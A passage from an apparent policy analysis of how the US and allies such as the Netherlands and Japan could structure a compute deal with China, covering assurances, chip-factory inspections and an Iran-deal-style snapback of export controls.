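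An ally that approved sales would also want protection against a later US policy reversal. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says erratic changes in US chip policy have made it hard for suppliers in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan.

American controls on AI models have caused similar worries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a US government letter that required a licence before any foreigner could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The company could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. ChinaTalk lists the loss of Fable and American threats to annex Greenland among recent allied grievances. For chip exports, an ally would therefore probably ask for a written exemption and a notice period before any change. Approval by Congress would be safer still but much harder to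 get.

**Security assurances** matter most to Japan and Taiwan. The United States could promise that the deal would not affect its defence commitments or arms sales. It could also demand that China limit where the machines and chips went, and allow inspections to check that a factory receiving a new scanner was not making chips for missiles. Inspectors could probably confirm that a machine was still in an approved factory, but tracking every chip it made would be much harder, so the limits and inspections would reduce the military risk without removing it.

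### Who decides when to restore the controls

Snapback, the restoration of controls after a violation, could not work without the allies. If Washington announced that China had exceeded its cap, Washington could stop HBM and foundry orders under US law, but the Netherlands and Japan would still have to stop licensing parts, unless Washington forced their companies to comply.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers an agreement whose members share export controls, with a common list of controlled destinations and an international authority that issues the licences. It finds that this arrangement is hard to protect against a member that later decides to break it.

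The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a useful precedent because US allies had their own right to enforce it, and could do so after Washington had left. Any participant could complain to the UN Security Council that Iran had seriously broken its commitments. UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a Russian or Chinese veto could not protect Iran. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and when it tried to restore the sanctions in 2020, most Council members said it no longer had the right. Britain, France and Germany used the same procedure successfully in 2025.

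A compute deal could copy the idea of restoring restrictions by default. The Dutch and Japanese governments could license parts and software for six months at a time and renew the licences only after inspectors confirmed that China was within its cap. Otherwise, the exports would stop without a new decision. China would dislike the uncertainty. Factory managers would probably stockpile parts, so the governments would also have to limit quantities.

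The allies and Washington would still need a way to judge disputed evidence. If Washington could order snapback alone, it might do so over an unrelated trade dispute, and ASML would lose business for no security reason. If every ally had to agree, a single government could block action to protect its sales. As a compromise, all the governments would suspend exports for 60 days when Washington presented evidence of a violation, so no single ally could prevent the first response. Each government would then decide separately whether to continue.

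### Would allies eager for sales agree anyway?

It may seem that allies would gladly relax their controls as soon as Washington stopped asking them to be strict, which would make some of these terms unnecessary. ASML and Tokyo Electron earn a lot in China, and Rostoum and Eitel expected Nvidia's exemptions to cause resentment in Europe.

That is probably true of servicing and may be true of some older scanners. It is less convincing for the rest of the package, because South Korea worries about Chinese competitors and the other three governments have their own security concerns.

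An ally eager for sales could also become less reliable when Washington wanted the sales to stop. Suppose the Dutch government approved the scanners without asking for anything, and ASML hired more staff and signed long service contracts in China. If inspectors then found a moderate violation, ASML and its suppliers would press the Dutch minister to treat it as a misunderstanding. Beijing could add to that pressure by threatening other Dutch businesses.

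Washington might therefore need to negotiate most carefully with the allies that seemed easiest to persuade. Before they approved any sales, it would want them to agree on what counted as a violation and when they would suspend licences. It might also have to offer to share the cost of cancelled contracts, because an ally that bore the whole loss would have a strong reason to keep selling.
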